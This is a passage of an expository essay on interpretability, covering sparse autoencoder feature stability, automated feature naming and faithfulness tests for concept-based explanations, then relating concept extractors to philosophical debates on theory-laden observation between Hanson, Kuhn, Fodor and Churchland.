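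Suppose the network represents a blue square as the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, at right angles and each of length 1. Separate features for blue and square rebuild this sum perfectly with two entries of 1, giving a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature, whose direction must also have length 1, rebuilds it perfectly with one entry of √2, giving a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature, even if the network always handles colour and shape separately.

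Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Features in the larger SAEs, however, could combine several concepts. When the researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one, the large SAE's "Albert Einstein" feature broke down into scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. This breakdown is rough, since the second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of SAE size is subjective and should depend on the task.

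### Rebuilding the decision from discovered concepts

The head of a CBM computes the decision from the concepts, but discovered concepts are a description added afterwards, so it is an open question whether they account for what the network did. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja test this with a surrogate, a simple model built to reproduce the network's output from the explanation alone.

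For each class i, the explanation supplies K concepts, a reading pᵢₖ of how strongly each is present in the image, and an importance αᵢₖ. The surrogate's score for the class is

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ.

This is the sum a reader would naturally do in their head, and it has no parameters to train. Kumar and Ahuja then measure the average error between the surrogate's raw class scores (logits) and the network's. They also measure half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1. If the network gives "cardinal" 0.9 and "tanager" 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.4 and 0.3 with the remaining 0.3 on other species, the probability error is ½(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.5, even though both give "cardinal" the highest probability.

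Earlier measures were more lenient. Many deleted the concepts rated important and measured the drop in accuracy. But setting a concept to zero may not remove it, and can produce activations unlike any the network normally has, where its behaviour is unpredictable. ICE's measure rebuilds the activations from the concepts and feeds them to the network's final layer, without using the concepts' importances. The measure from another method, ConceptSHAP, trains an extra network with about a million parameters to do the rebuilding.

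Kumar and Ahuja checked the measures on explanations of known quality. For the perfect explanation, they used the weights of the network's final layer. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concept directions too. The table shows how often each surrogate matched the network's top answer, and the probability error of the linear surrogate.

| Explanation | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate | Linear surrogate | Linear surrogate: probability error |
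|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

With ICE's surrogate, random importances got a perfect score. ConceptSHAP's surrogate performed far better with meaningless concepts than with perfect ones. Poor training may partly explain that result. The preprint *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) lists a starting learning rate of 0.1 in its supplement, a hundred times the optimiser's usual default. Even so, a measure that depends on how well someone trained the surrogate is a poor measure of the explanation. The 97.5% in the middle row shows a general problem with comparing top answers, which can agree even when nearly all the probabilities are wrong.

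Kumar and Ahuja scored seven methods on an object-recognition network, with five concepts per class. CDISCO uses a method related to PCA. MCD and HU-MCD can represent each concept as a subspace of several dimensions instead of a single direction.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
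| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

The fully random explanation had a logit error of 3.17 on the same network, about what a surrogate would get by returning zero for every class. Four of the seven methods had an even higher error. Even the SAE put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes, and MCD had a lower error than the SAE when predicting attributes of faces.

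Kumar and Ahuja's main explanation is that most of these methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class. The "cardinal" concepts then give unreliable readings on a photograph of a tanager, but the surrogate needs a score for every class. This weakens any answer to "Why a cardinal and not a tanager?", which needs both scores. If the question is only "What in this picture looks like a cardinal?", defenders could fairly reply that such methods only set out to explain the winning class. Adding concepts steadily improved only MCD and HU-MCD, and their gains soon levelled off.

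The test covers only the final layer, which is already linear and the easiest part of the network to explain. A good score also guarantees little about the concepts. An explanation can score perfectly with a single concept per class, the direction the network itself uses for that class. Such an explanation would say only that an image was classified as a cardinal because it looks like a cardinal.

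### Whether the same features come back

If an SAE finds the concepts a network uses, training it again from a different random starting point should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For a smaller SAE on a smaller model, Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and with nine starting points about 35% of features still appeared in only one SAE. Many of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a single run misses features that people would have found useful.

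Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on vision models also learn different concepts from one run to the next. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found an average similarity of about 0.5 between matched features from different runs. They take this to mean that roughly half the concepts survive, but the average would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees. Their solution keeps each concept direction close to a weighted average of real activations. This made the features about as stable as those from older factoring methods, and the SAE still reconstructed activations better than those methods did.

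Instability is less damaging if the runs are describing the same thing in different ways. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that they often are. A small example shows how this can happen. Let one SAE have three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another have features along

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3.

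These features are also at right angles to each other and span the same space as the other set. But no feature in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so by the usual threshold the two SAEs have no features in common.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Their SAEs each had 16,384 features, and Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller SAEs share more features across runs. Most features came back in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words and punctuation, and removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. As a group, however, the unstable features occupied similar regions of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs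 from the features that recurred most across many runs, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

Whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the same features in different training runs depends heavily on design choices. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency of 0.80 for well-chosen TopK SAEs and want researchers to measure it routinely. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. With 256, most features had almost stopped firing, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable. Statistics from a single run also predicted fairly well which features would recur, which would spare researchers from training several SAEs.

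Stable features can still be wrong because, as with CBM extractors, agreement between runs can't rule out a mistake they all share. All the SAEs in these comparisons have the same objective, so if it rewards merging "blue" and "square", they may all merge them. Song and colleagues did find that consistency went along with recovering the true features in artificial data, which is some reassurance.

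### Features that look meaningful by accident

Artificial data let researchers check learned features against the true ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features and gave each SAE the capacity to learn exactly that many. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common.

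On real language models, the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and did about as well at editing facts in the model's output. The restriction is fairly loose, because a similarity of 0.8 to the starting direction leaves 36% of the squared length free to change. When the directions couldn't move at all, the explained variation dropped from 0.85 to 0.58. So training does help, but the usual scores are too easy to achieve to show how much.

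Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model itself. In many settings, SAEs trained on these random models got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. One possible reason is that a random network preserves some of the structure of its input, so a feature can respond to a particular word even though the network has learned nothing about it. However, features from random models mostly responded to one or a few word fragments, while those from trained models became more varied in later layers. An easily named feature may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned.

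### Errors in naming a feature

Training gives each feature a number and a direction but no name. When there are tens of thousands of features, another language model usually names them. For example, Korznikov and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model then used the description to guess which of 100 new passages activated the feature. Half of the passages did.

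Paulo and Belrose ran a similar test on 200 passages per feature. The average score was 0.72, where random guessing would score 0.5, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62. If we read the score as the share of correct guesses, the average description led to a wrong guess on 28% of passages. Some of those mistakes come from the model that makes the guesses, and some from features that have no simple meaning, so the 28% doesn't only measure errors in the descriptions.

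Other cases are clearly naming errors. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that responds specifically and consistently to the word "Hates" in film titles. Its existing description was "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to fit that description didn't activate it. *FADE* (2025) traces some bad descriptions to the example texts. Its dataset omitted certain items, such as line breaks, so the model describing the features that respond to those items had no examples of them.

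Descriptions that are too broad are especially easy to miss. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the description will probably just be "Tom", and it will get a perfect score. In an informal check, about half of the tested features had near-perfect descriptions, and the rest had descriptions that were too broad to varying degrees.

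Balanced test sets hide the error of giving a feature too broad a name. Suppose a feature responds to 1 passage in 1,000, and its name fits all of those passages but also 10% of the others. In a test with 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that don't, the name correctly classifies all of the first group and about 45 of the second, a score of 95%. But in 100,000 ordinary passages, the feature responds to 100 and the name fits about 10,090, so about 99% of the passages that fit the name don't activate the feature.

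*Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains why several tests are necessary. Asking a model to write new texts from a feature's name penalises names that are too broad, because many of the texts won't activate the feature. Asking it to recognise known examples penalises names that are too narrow. A name can be based on the inputs that activate a feature or on the words the feature promotes in the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared the two kinds of name. For some features, they described different things even though both passed their tests.

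### What discovery removes and what it moves

Discovering concepts in the network avoids errors from noisy concept labels because it doesn't train on any. The network also stays fixed, so its activations don't shift to fit a badly chosen concept list. A wrong name is easier to correct than a badly trained extractor, because changing the name doesn't alter the features. But renaming can't fix a feature that mixes crests with red plumage.

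Discovered concepts can still mislead someone reading the explanation, because a person or model has to name scores that already exist and may not find names that fit. In a CBM, people choose the names before training, which may then fail to produce matching scores. In both cases, the user may read "because of the crest" next to a number that doesn't track crests. People also choose the constraint, the number of features and the example texts, so the vocabulary of discovered concepts doesn't come from the network alone.

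Discovered concepts can be incomplete too. An SAE that explains 85% of the variation in the activations leaves 15% that no concept captures, and that remainder may decide a close case, as the unnamed activations did for the two crows. A hospital that needs to know about bone spurs may also find no feature for them. It would then need radiologists to label x-rays, as the CBM did.

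## What it means for observation to be theory-laden

People's choices shape what a concept-based explanation can report, whether they list the concepts before training or name patterns in a network afterwards. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about a similar dependence in human observation. An observation is theory-laden if it depends on what the observer already believes or assumes. "Theory" has a broad meaning in this debate. In *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, the psychologists Brewer and Lambert use it for all higher-level knowledge, which would include both a physicist's equations and the belief that hearts on playing cards are red.

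The term covers three different claims. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish child with a rash.

| Claim | What it would mean for the doctor |
|---|---|
| Beliefs alter what people perceive | A doctor who expects measles sees faint marks as red spots. |
| Producing or using evidence assumes a theory | A thermometer reading is evidence of fever only if thermometers respond to heat in the expected way. |
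| The meaning of a report depends on a theory | "The child has measles symptoms" makes sense only to someone with the concept of that disease. |

One of these claims can be true without the others. A camera has no beliefs, but anyone who uses its pictures as evidence still relies on assumptions about how it works.

### Theory in the instruments

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that evidence in physics always assumes theory. His *Physical Theory and Experiment* starts from the advice of the physiologist Claude Bernard, who wanted scientists to set their theories aside during an experiment and record the facts. Duhem thought this was hard but possible in physiology. After cutting a nerve root, a physiologist can report whether a limb still moves, whatever the theory predicted. But nobody can adjust a physicist's instrument or interpret its reading without a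 theory of how it works. A chemist or physiologist who uses a thermometer also relies on physical theory.

This makes it hard to test one hypothesis at a time. F. E. Neumann held that polarised light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarisation. O. Wiener worked out that an experiment should then produce light and dark bands, found none, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's view was consistent with the result if intensity measured potential energy instead. The missing bands proved that at least one assumption was false, but not which one.

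Replacing human observers with machines doesn't remove this dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), the philosopher Paul Feyerabend imagined equipment that registers a quantity of interest, and argued that its output could test a theory as well as records of human perception could. Someone would still have to assume that the equipment responds to the right quantity. The encyclopedia also lists Feyerabend among the philosophers who argued that scientists can't test a theory against evidence without committing to that theory, though this commitment doesn't always guarantee a favourable result.

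### Seeing and describing

The best-known argument about seeing itself comes from *Patterns of Discovery* (Hanson, 1965; first published in 1958). Hanson imagines two astronomers watching the dawn. Tycho Brahe believes that the sun moves around the earth, and Johannes Kepler believes that the earth moves. The same light reaches their eyes, and both could draw the same yellow-white disc above the horizon. Hanson nevertheless denies that they simply see the same thing and interpret it differently.

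Hanson rejects this because interpreting is an activity that people can be halfway through. A historian can be halfway through interpreting a war, but nobody is ever halfway through seeing a line drawing of a cube as a box viewed from above. When the cube seems to flip, the lines stay the same, and the viewer doesn't first see a neutral pattern and then add a thought. Hanson says the organisation of what the viewer sees has changed, and that Tycho and Kepler differ in a similar way.

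However, Hanson also accepts that in one sense the two astronomers see the same thing, since both are aware of the same object. His argument therefore leaves open whether they would disagree about the disc's colour or position, which astronomical tests usually depend on.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) was more interested in the categories available to an observer. In *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, he describes how astronomers recorded Uranus as a star at least 17 times between 1690 and 1781. William Herschel then saw through a better telescope that it looked like a small disc, found that it moved, and announced a new comet. Another astronomer suggested that it was a planet only months later, after attempts to fit a comet's orbit had failed. The earlier observers had seen the light in the right place but classified it as a star, a category they already knew.

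Kuhn also argued that theories affect what observation reports mean. People who think heat is a fluid and people who think it is molecular motion can both report a "temperature" but understand the word differently. They can still agree about the data. For example, the chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier reported the same water levels in a test of gases, although Priestley took the change in level to measure a substance called phlogiston and Lavoisier took it to measure oxygen.

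### Evidence from experiments and history

Kuhn's main psychological evidence was an experiment that Bruner and Postman published in 1949. They briefly showed people playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour. People reported a black four of hearts, for example, as an ordinary red one. After repeated exposures they began to say something looked wrong, and eventually described the cards correctly. Kuhn thought the participants had at first lacked the category they needed.

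The experiment doesn't show how the cards looked to participants. Siegel and Silins point out in *Theory Dependence and Observation* that expectation may have changed participants' visual experience or only the belief they formed about it. Someone who glimpses a heart might see its colour poorly and guess red. Kuhn also cautioned that such experiments could only be suggestive about science. An experimenter can tell participants which card they were shown, but scientists have no such authority to consult about nature.

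A 1981 experiment by Gunstone and White, which Brewer and Lambert describe, is closer to scientific work. First-year college students watched an iron ball and a plastic ball fall, and recorded what they observed. Those who had expected the heavier ball to fall faster were more likely to report observations that supported this. But this result also concerns reports, so it doesn't show whether the students saw the balls differently or resolved a close call in favour of their prediction.

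Arthur Worthington's belief that splashes were symmetrical affected which of his observations he treated as important. In 1875 he began studying falling drops by lighting them with brief flashes and drawing the image that remained in his eyes. The drawings showed symmetrical splashes, but photographs he took in 1894 showed irregular ones. When he returned to the old drawings, he found that some of them also showed irregular splashes, which he had dismissed as accidents. His drawings are sometimes taken as a clear case of theory distorting perception, but in these cases he had seen the irregularity well enough to draw it.

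The early drawings of Saturn can also be interpreted in more than one way. Galileo, who had already discovered moons around Jupiter, drew Saturn with a moon on each side. For the next 50 years, astronomers typically drew it with moons or handles, and none drew rings. Brewer and Lambert think that belief in moons distorted what the astronomers saw. But that belief doesn't explain the handles, which look more like an attempt to record an unfamiliar shape through a poor telescope. Lacking the concept of a ring may have affected the astronomers more than believing in moons did.

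The strongest historical evidence comes from cases where someone secretly removed what people claimed to observe. In the early twentieth century, Pettersson's laboratory assistants watched a screen for faint flashes caused by particles. A visiting physicist, James Chadwick, sometimes secretly changed the equipment so that no particles could reach the screen, but the assistants still reported flashes at nearly the same rate. Similarly, observers in the French physicist Blondlot's laboratory kept reporting "N-rays", a supposed new form of radiation, after a visitor had disturbed the apparatus meant to produce them.

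Expectation doesn't always determine what people see, even when an observation is difficult. Before Venus passed in front of the sun in 1874, astronomers used models to practise recognising the "black drop effect", in which the planet's image appears to stretch. Siegel and Silins note that most of them failed to see it during the real event.

### Fodor's closed module

In *Observation Reconsidered*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1984) defends theory-neutral observation against Hanson and Kuhn. He accepts that perception involves inference, because many different scenes could produce the same image on the retina and the visual system needs background assumptions to choose between them. But he denies that the visual system can use everything the perceiver believes.

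The main evidence is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in arrowheads that point inwards, and the second line looks longer. Fodor gives the textbook explanation:

1. The visual system treats each figure as a corner in three dimensions. The line with ordinary arrowheads looks like an edge that juts out, and the other like an edge that recedes.
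2. It therefore treats the second line as farther away.
3. Both lines produce images of the same size on the retina. An object's size is roughly its distance multiplied by the angle it takes up in the field of view, so the line that seems farther away must also be longer.

The visual system infers the lengths of the lines from general assumptions about the world, including one about corners. Yet people who have measured the lines, and even people who know this explanation, still see one as longer, because the measurement doesn't affect the inference.

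Fodor calls a mechanism of this kind a module. It makes inferences, but only from its input and a limited stock of background information. For example, a module for understanding speech needs a grammar, because nouns share no sound that would identify them. It doesn't need to know what a speaker is likely to say. If it used that knowledge freely, people would tend to hear what they expected and have trouble with surprising sentences.

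In this account, modules determine how things look, and a later process determines what a person believes. The later process can use everything the person knows, so nobody familiar with the illusion believes that the lines differ. Each module's output is also limited to certain properties. Fodor expects the output of vision to include "red" but not "proton", so the visual system can never indicate that a proton is in view.

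Fodor thinks this helps explain why scientists agree as often as they do. Researchers with rival theories can see the same result, even when it contradicts a theory they like.

The argument mainly concerns the effect of current beliefs on current perception, which Fodor calls synchronic penetration. He accepts that experience can change a module over time, since children learn the language they hear around them. He calls this diachronic penetration and suspects it has narrow limits.

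### Churchland's reply

Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, objects that a closed module wouldn't be neutral even if Fodor were right about how it works. Churchland counts an observation as theory-neutral only if its truth doesn't depend on any general assumption that might be false. Building such an assumption into everyone's visual system doesn't make it true. If everyone has the same built-in theory, the result is what Churchland calls "a universal dogmatism".

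Churchland also argues that perception is much more open than Fodor believes. Fodor (1988) answers each piece of Churchland's evidence in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*.

| Churchland's evidence | Fodor's reply |
|---|---|
| People can make an ambiguous drawing flip by changing what they assume it shows. | They do it by looking at a different point. People can also raise their heart rate by exercising, but that doesn't mean beliefs control the heart. |
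| People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down adapt in about a week, and are disoriented again for a short time when they take them off. | Growing bodies constantly have to readjust the link between sight and movement. Adaptation depends on moving around actively, and nobody has shown that learning physics has a similar effect. |
| Many nerve fibres run from higher brain areas back towards the senses. | Nobody knows what they do. |
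| Trained musicians hear structure in music that other people miss. | They may have learned new labels and theories for the same experience. |

Fodor has the better case on the effect of current beliefs, and Churchland says that none of the philosophers Fodor attacks thought that merely adopting a theory changes how things look. Churchland's examples involve long practice, and Fodor's position is weaker there because the textbook explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion also involves learning. Fodor himself mentions that children, who have less experience of edges and corners, are less susceptible to it. The illusion can support both sides, since experience may have produced an assumption that knowledge can no longer override.

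Churchland argues that people could learn to describe their sensations differently even if the sensations themselves never changed. He imagines a community that believes heat is a fluid called caloric. When its members touch a hot kettle, they immediately judge that it has a high caloric pressure. Lukewarm water also feels different to each of their hands after one has been in hot water and the other in cold, and this illusion persists even when they know its cause. One of their philosophers could use Fodor's argument to conclude that judgements about caloric pressure are theory-neutral, even though caloric doesn't exist.

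Fodor replies that the argument is about experiences, not the words people use for them. The water would feel the same if the community gave up its theory. But he also says that modules produce judgements about how things appear, and a judgement requires concepts. If a module's concepts don't fit the world, its judgements will be wrong in the same way every time.

Churchland's argument about meaning applies to every observation report:

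1. A judgement applies a concept to something.
2. A concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of beliefs.
3. Such a network is a theory about what kinds of things exist and how they are related.
4. Every judgement therefore assumes a theory, including judgements about what someone observes.

Fodor rejects the second step. He suggests that "white" might mean what it does because of its connection to white things, whatever else a speaker believes about them. Churchland answers that observation reports are theory-laden even if beliefs determine only part of their meaning. Fodor replies that a word can always appear among other beliefs without getting its meaning from them. The disagreement resembles the earlier question of what makes a unit a crest detector, where the answer depended on whether we considered the unit's causal link to crests or the head's use of the score.

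Much of the dispute comes from different standards of neutrality. Fodor grants that modules are biased, but says the bias concerns matters such as how solid objects project onto the retina, which few scientific disputes depend on. Rival scientists can therefore use vision as common ground. Churchland asks whether any observation is free of assumptions, and Fodor doesn't claim that it is. Shared assumptions don't prevent observation from settling many disagreements, but if they are mistaken, everyone who relies on them can make the same mistakes.

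### When beliefs affect perception

In *Two Dimensions of Perceptual Theory Ladenness*, Ishida and Tsugita separate this dispute's questions about perceptual judgement from its questions about perceptual experience. Later research on cognitive penetration, the influence of beliefs and other mental states on perception, has mostly focused on whether experience itself changes.

Brewer and Lambert think Fodor is right about illusions but wrong about perception in general. They cite Leeper's 1935 study of a drawing that people can see as either a young woman or an old one. Nearly everyone who had first seen a clear picture of the young woman saw her in the ambiguous drawing, and the same was true of the old woman. In a 1961 study by Bugelski and Alampay, people who had first seen pictures of animals were more likely to see a rat in a drawing that can also be seen as a man, even though none of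 those pictures showed a rat. These results are harder to dismiss as differences in labelling, because the two ways of seeing such a drawing are plainly different experiences. Fodor could still reply that the earlier pictures changed where people looked.

Siegel and Silins describe two later experiments on simpler properties. In one, people classified a colourless banana as yellow. In the other, they matched a racially ambiguous face to different levels of brightness, depending on the racial label underneath. If these effects are perceptual, they involve features that a module is supposed to detect without help from belief. However, the banana's apparent colour could come from a link between shape and colour that vision has learned from long experience, and a closed module could contain such a link. Siegel and Silins say it remains highly controversial whether beliefs or expectations can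 affect the early stages of vision. Brewer and Lambert cite Zenon Pylyshyn, who argues that early vision is closed to belief but vision as a whole is not.

In *Susceptibility to the Muller-Lyer Illusion*, McCauley and Henrich (2006) return to older findings about the illusion that they think philosophers had neglected.

Brewer and Lambert conclude that theory strongly affects perception only when the stimulus is ambiguous or degraded, or when the judgement is difficult. A scientist's beliefs are unlikely to change how they read a clear dial. This fits the evidence well, since Bruner and Postman showed their cards briefly, Chadwick's hosts were watching for faint flashes, and early telescopes gave poor images of Saturn. The astronomers who did not see the black drop show that difficulty makes this effect possible but not certain.

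The conclusion has two limits. First, scientists often work with the weakest signals their instruments can detect, as Brewer and Lambert say of astronomers, so the difficult cases may be the ones that matter most. Second, the conclusion applies to the beliefs people hold but not to the assumptions built into perception, so a better view protects an observer from wishful thinking more reliably than from a built-in mistake. The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are large, clear and steady, and people can look at them for as long as they like, but an assumption about corners still makes one look longer.

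### What this means for a concept extractor

Once trained, a standard CBM's extractor has the main features of Fodor's module. It infers concepts from pixels using learned regularities, and neither the head's decision nor the user's knowledge can alter a reading while the extractor is producing it. This is an advantage because if a preliminary prediction of "cardinal" could raise the crest score, the crest would no longer be independent evidence for that prediction.

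But a closed extractor still has assumptions. Suppose nearly every bird with a black mask in its training data also has a crest. The extractor may learn to treat the mask as a sign of a crest, much as the visual system treats certain arrowheads as signs of a corner. It may then return 0.9 for "crest" even on a sharp photograph of a male common yellowthroat, which has a black mask but no crest.

A user who knows the species can set the score to 0, but this corrects only the value that the head receives. The extractor will make the same mistake with the next yellowthroat, just as the lines still look unequal after someone measures them. The extractor is closed to the user's beliefs, which protects its readings from false beliefs but also prevents true ones from correcting them. Changing the readings requires further training or a different extractor.

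The extractor's categories are also fixed. Bruner and Postman's participants eventually recognised the strange cards after seeing them several times, but an extractor with one unit for "red heart" and another for "black spade" will give a black heart the same scores every time. Those scores can indicate a red heart, a black spade, both or neither, but not a black heart. Uranus remained in the astronomers' records as a point of light that later observers could reclassify, whereas the head of a CBM receives only the scores.

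Outside assumptions can enter during training, often through the concept labels. For example, an extractor trained on CUB's species-level labels has the assumption that all birds of a species look alike built into it, even though nobody supplies that assumption as a belief when the system is in use.

Whether such an assumption is harmful depends on the question. An extractor that infers the crest from the rest of the bird can still help tell typical cardinals from tanagers, but it can't show whether a particular cardinal has lost its crest feathers. Fodor's defence of shared perceptual bias is limited in the same way, because a bias is harmless only in disputes that don't depend on it.

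## Can an explanation be independent of its vocabulary?

An extractor can report only the concepts on its list, and its readings depend on assumptions it acquired in training. A designer might hope to remove this dependence with a better list or better training, but there is a general argument that nobody can remove it completely:

1. Anyone who gives an explanation has to use some vocabulary.
2. Applying that vocabulary to a particular case relies on assumptions.
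3. What the vocabulary can't express can't appear in the explanation.
4. Therefore, no explanation is independent of its vocabulary.

We can check an explanation even though every check also needs a vocabulary and assumptions. A vocabulary that contains "crest" but not "wing bar" prevents an explanation from mentioning wing bars, but it doesn't determine whether the bird has a crest.

### Testing the premises

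For a CBM with hard concepts, the third premise holds exactly. Two photographs with the same concept values get the same explanation, even if they differ in other ways, and three yes-or-no concepts allow only 2³ = 8 descriptions. A system can combine the concepts "red plumage" and "crest" to describe a red bird with a crest, but it can't specify whether the crest itself is red.

A system can still show that its vocabulary has a gap by reporting how much its unnamed activations contributed to a decision.

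The second premise is also true, but the assumptions may be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who watches an unknown liquid drip into a litmus solution. The observer could report a change of colour, a pH below 7 or an acid, and each report requires more assumptions than the one before. A radiologist could likewise replace "bone spur" with "a bright projection at the edge of the joint", which is safer but less useful to a doctor. The encyclopedia also raises the question of what harm correct assumptions do, since a number in a notebook is of little use to a scientist who can't recognise it as a patient's temperature.

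Pictures seem to contradict the first premise. A photograph of a cardinal with its head highlighted contains no words, and scientists often record results as drawings, photographs or graphs. Such records can also outlast the ideas of the people who made them. Babylonian astrologers recorded eclipses to make predictions, and geophysicists now use those records to study why the Earth's day is getting longer.

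But a picture explains a decision only to someone who knows which of its features matter. The highlighted patch covers the crest, the black mask and part of the bill, and the decision could depend on any of them. A viewer who concludes "because of the crest" has supplied that concept themselves. The picture is still useful evidence, because someone with a better vocabulary can reinterpret it.

Raw activations have the opposite problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can read every number in a network exactly and repeat every experiment perfectly without understanding the network. They say an explanation has to condense what happened into a form that helps people understand it. Making it shorter isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. A full list of the network's calculations would be a complete causal account, but its vocabulary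 would be numbered units and arithmetic, and nobody could tell from it whether the crest mattered.

An experimenter could also demonstrate the effect without describing it, by editing the crest out of a photograph and showing that the answer changes. But the edit also changes the outline of the head and the amount of red in the picture. Anyone who attributes the new answer to the missing crest assumes that those other changes made no difference. Still, whether the answer changed doesn't depend on how anyone describes the edit. Interventions therefore can't replace a vocabulary, but they can show that a claim made in one is false.

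The argument succeeds if an explanation is something a person can understand and pass on. It doesn't apply to all the evidence for an explanation, because people can record or produce some of that evidence before they have the right words for it.

### How theory enters machine learning

Some scientists hope that machine learning can avoid such assumptions by finding patterns in data without any theory, where "theory" includes any knowledge or prior conception of the subject. *The Devil in the Data* (Andrews, 2023) argues that this is impossible. A revised version of the paper, *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025), bases the argument on the nature of induction, or drawing general conclusions from a limited number of cases. A person needs a concept of a thing even to count several experiences as cases of it.

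Andrews also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, a set of mathematical results about learning from data. Suppose a system has to learn a yes-or-no rule from two features, "crest" and "black mask". The features have four possible combinations, and the training data give the right answer for three. Two rules fit those three answers, but they disagree about the fourth combination. If all rules are equally likely, any learning method will be right about that combination half the time. A method can do better only if it favours some rules over others and those rules are in fact more likely to be correct.

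These theorems show that learning needs some assumption about regularities in the data, though Andrews acknowledges that their philosophical implications are difficult. The assumption could be as general as a preference for simple rules, so the theorems don't show that learning about birds requires knowledge of birds. Andrews finds subject-specific theory in how people formulate the problem, collect the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. For example, the designers of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, gave it information about related proteins and the known structures of similar ones.

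Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument to interpretability research. They say the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and what they want to use the explanation for. Even methods that discover concepts without labels rely on assumptions. For example, a researcher who chooses a TopK sparse autoencoder assumes that a feature with a small activation is rarely important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that researchers can agree on the data and the statistics but still disagree about what an explanation measures.

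Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, think that calling everything theory-laden hides important differences. By "theory" they mean knowledge of the field in which people will use the model, such as biology. They separate building a model from using it and introduce three terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-indifference | a step in building the model requires no knowledge of the field | adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors |
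| Theory-infection | the finished model contains ideas from the field that played no explicit part in building it | categories that biologists used to organise the training data |
| Theory-aid | scientists use knowledge of the field to interpret the model | comparing what a cancer classifier has learned with a standard catalogue of gene functions |

They contrast neural networks with a standard model of epidemics. The epidemic model has no path from "infected" back to "susceptible" because its designers assume that people become immune, which is a claim from immunology. Training a network requires no such claim. The revised version, *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (2025), describes a hypothetical engineer who has built a network to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain images and could retrain it to detect arthritis in knee images without knowing anything about knees.

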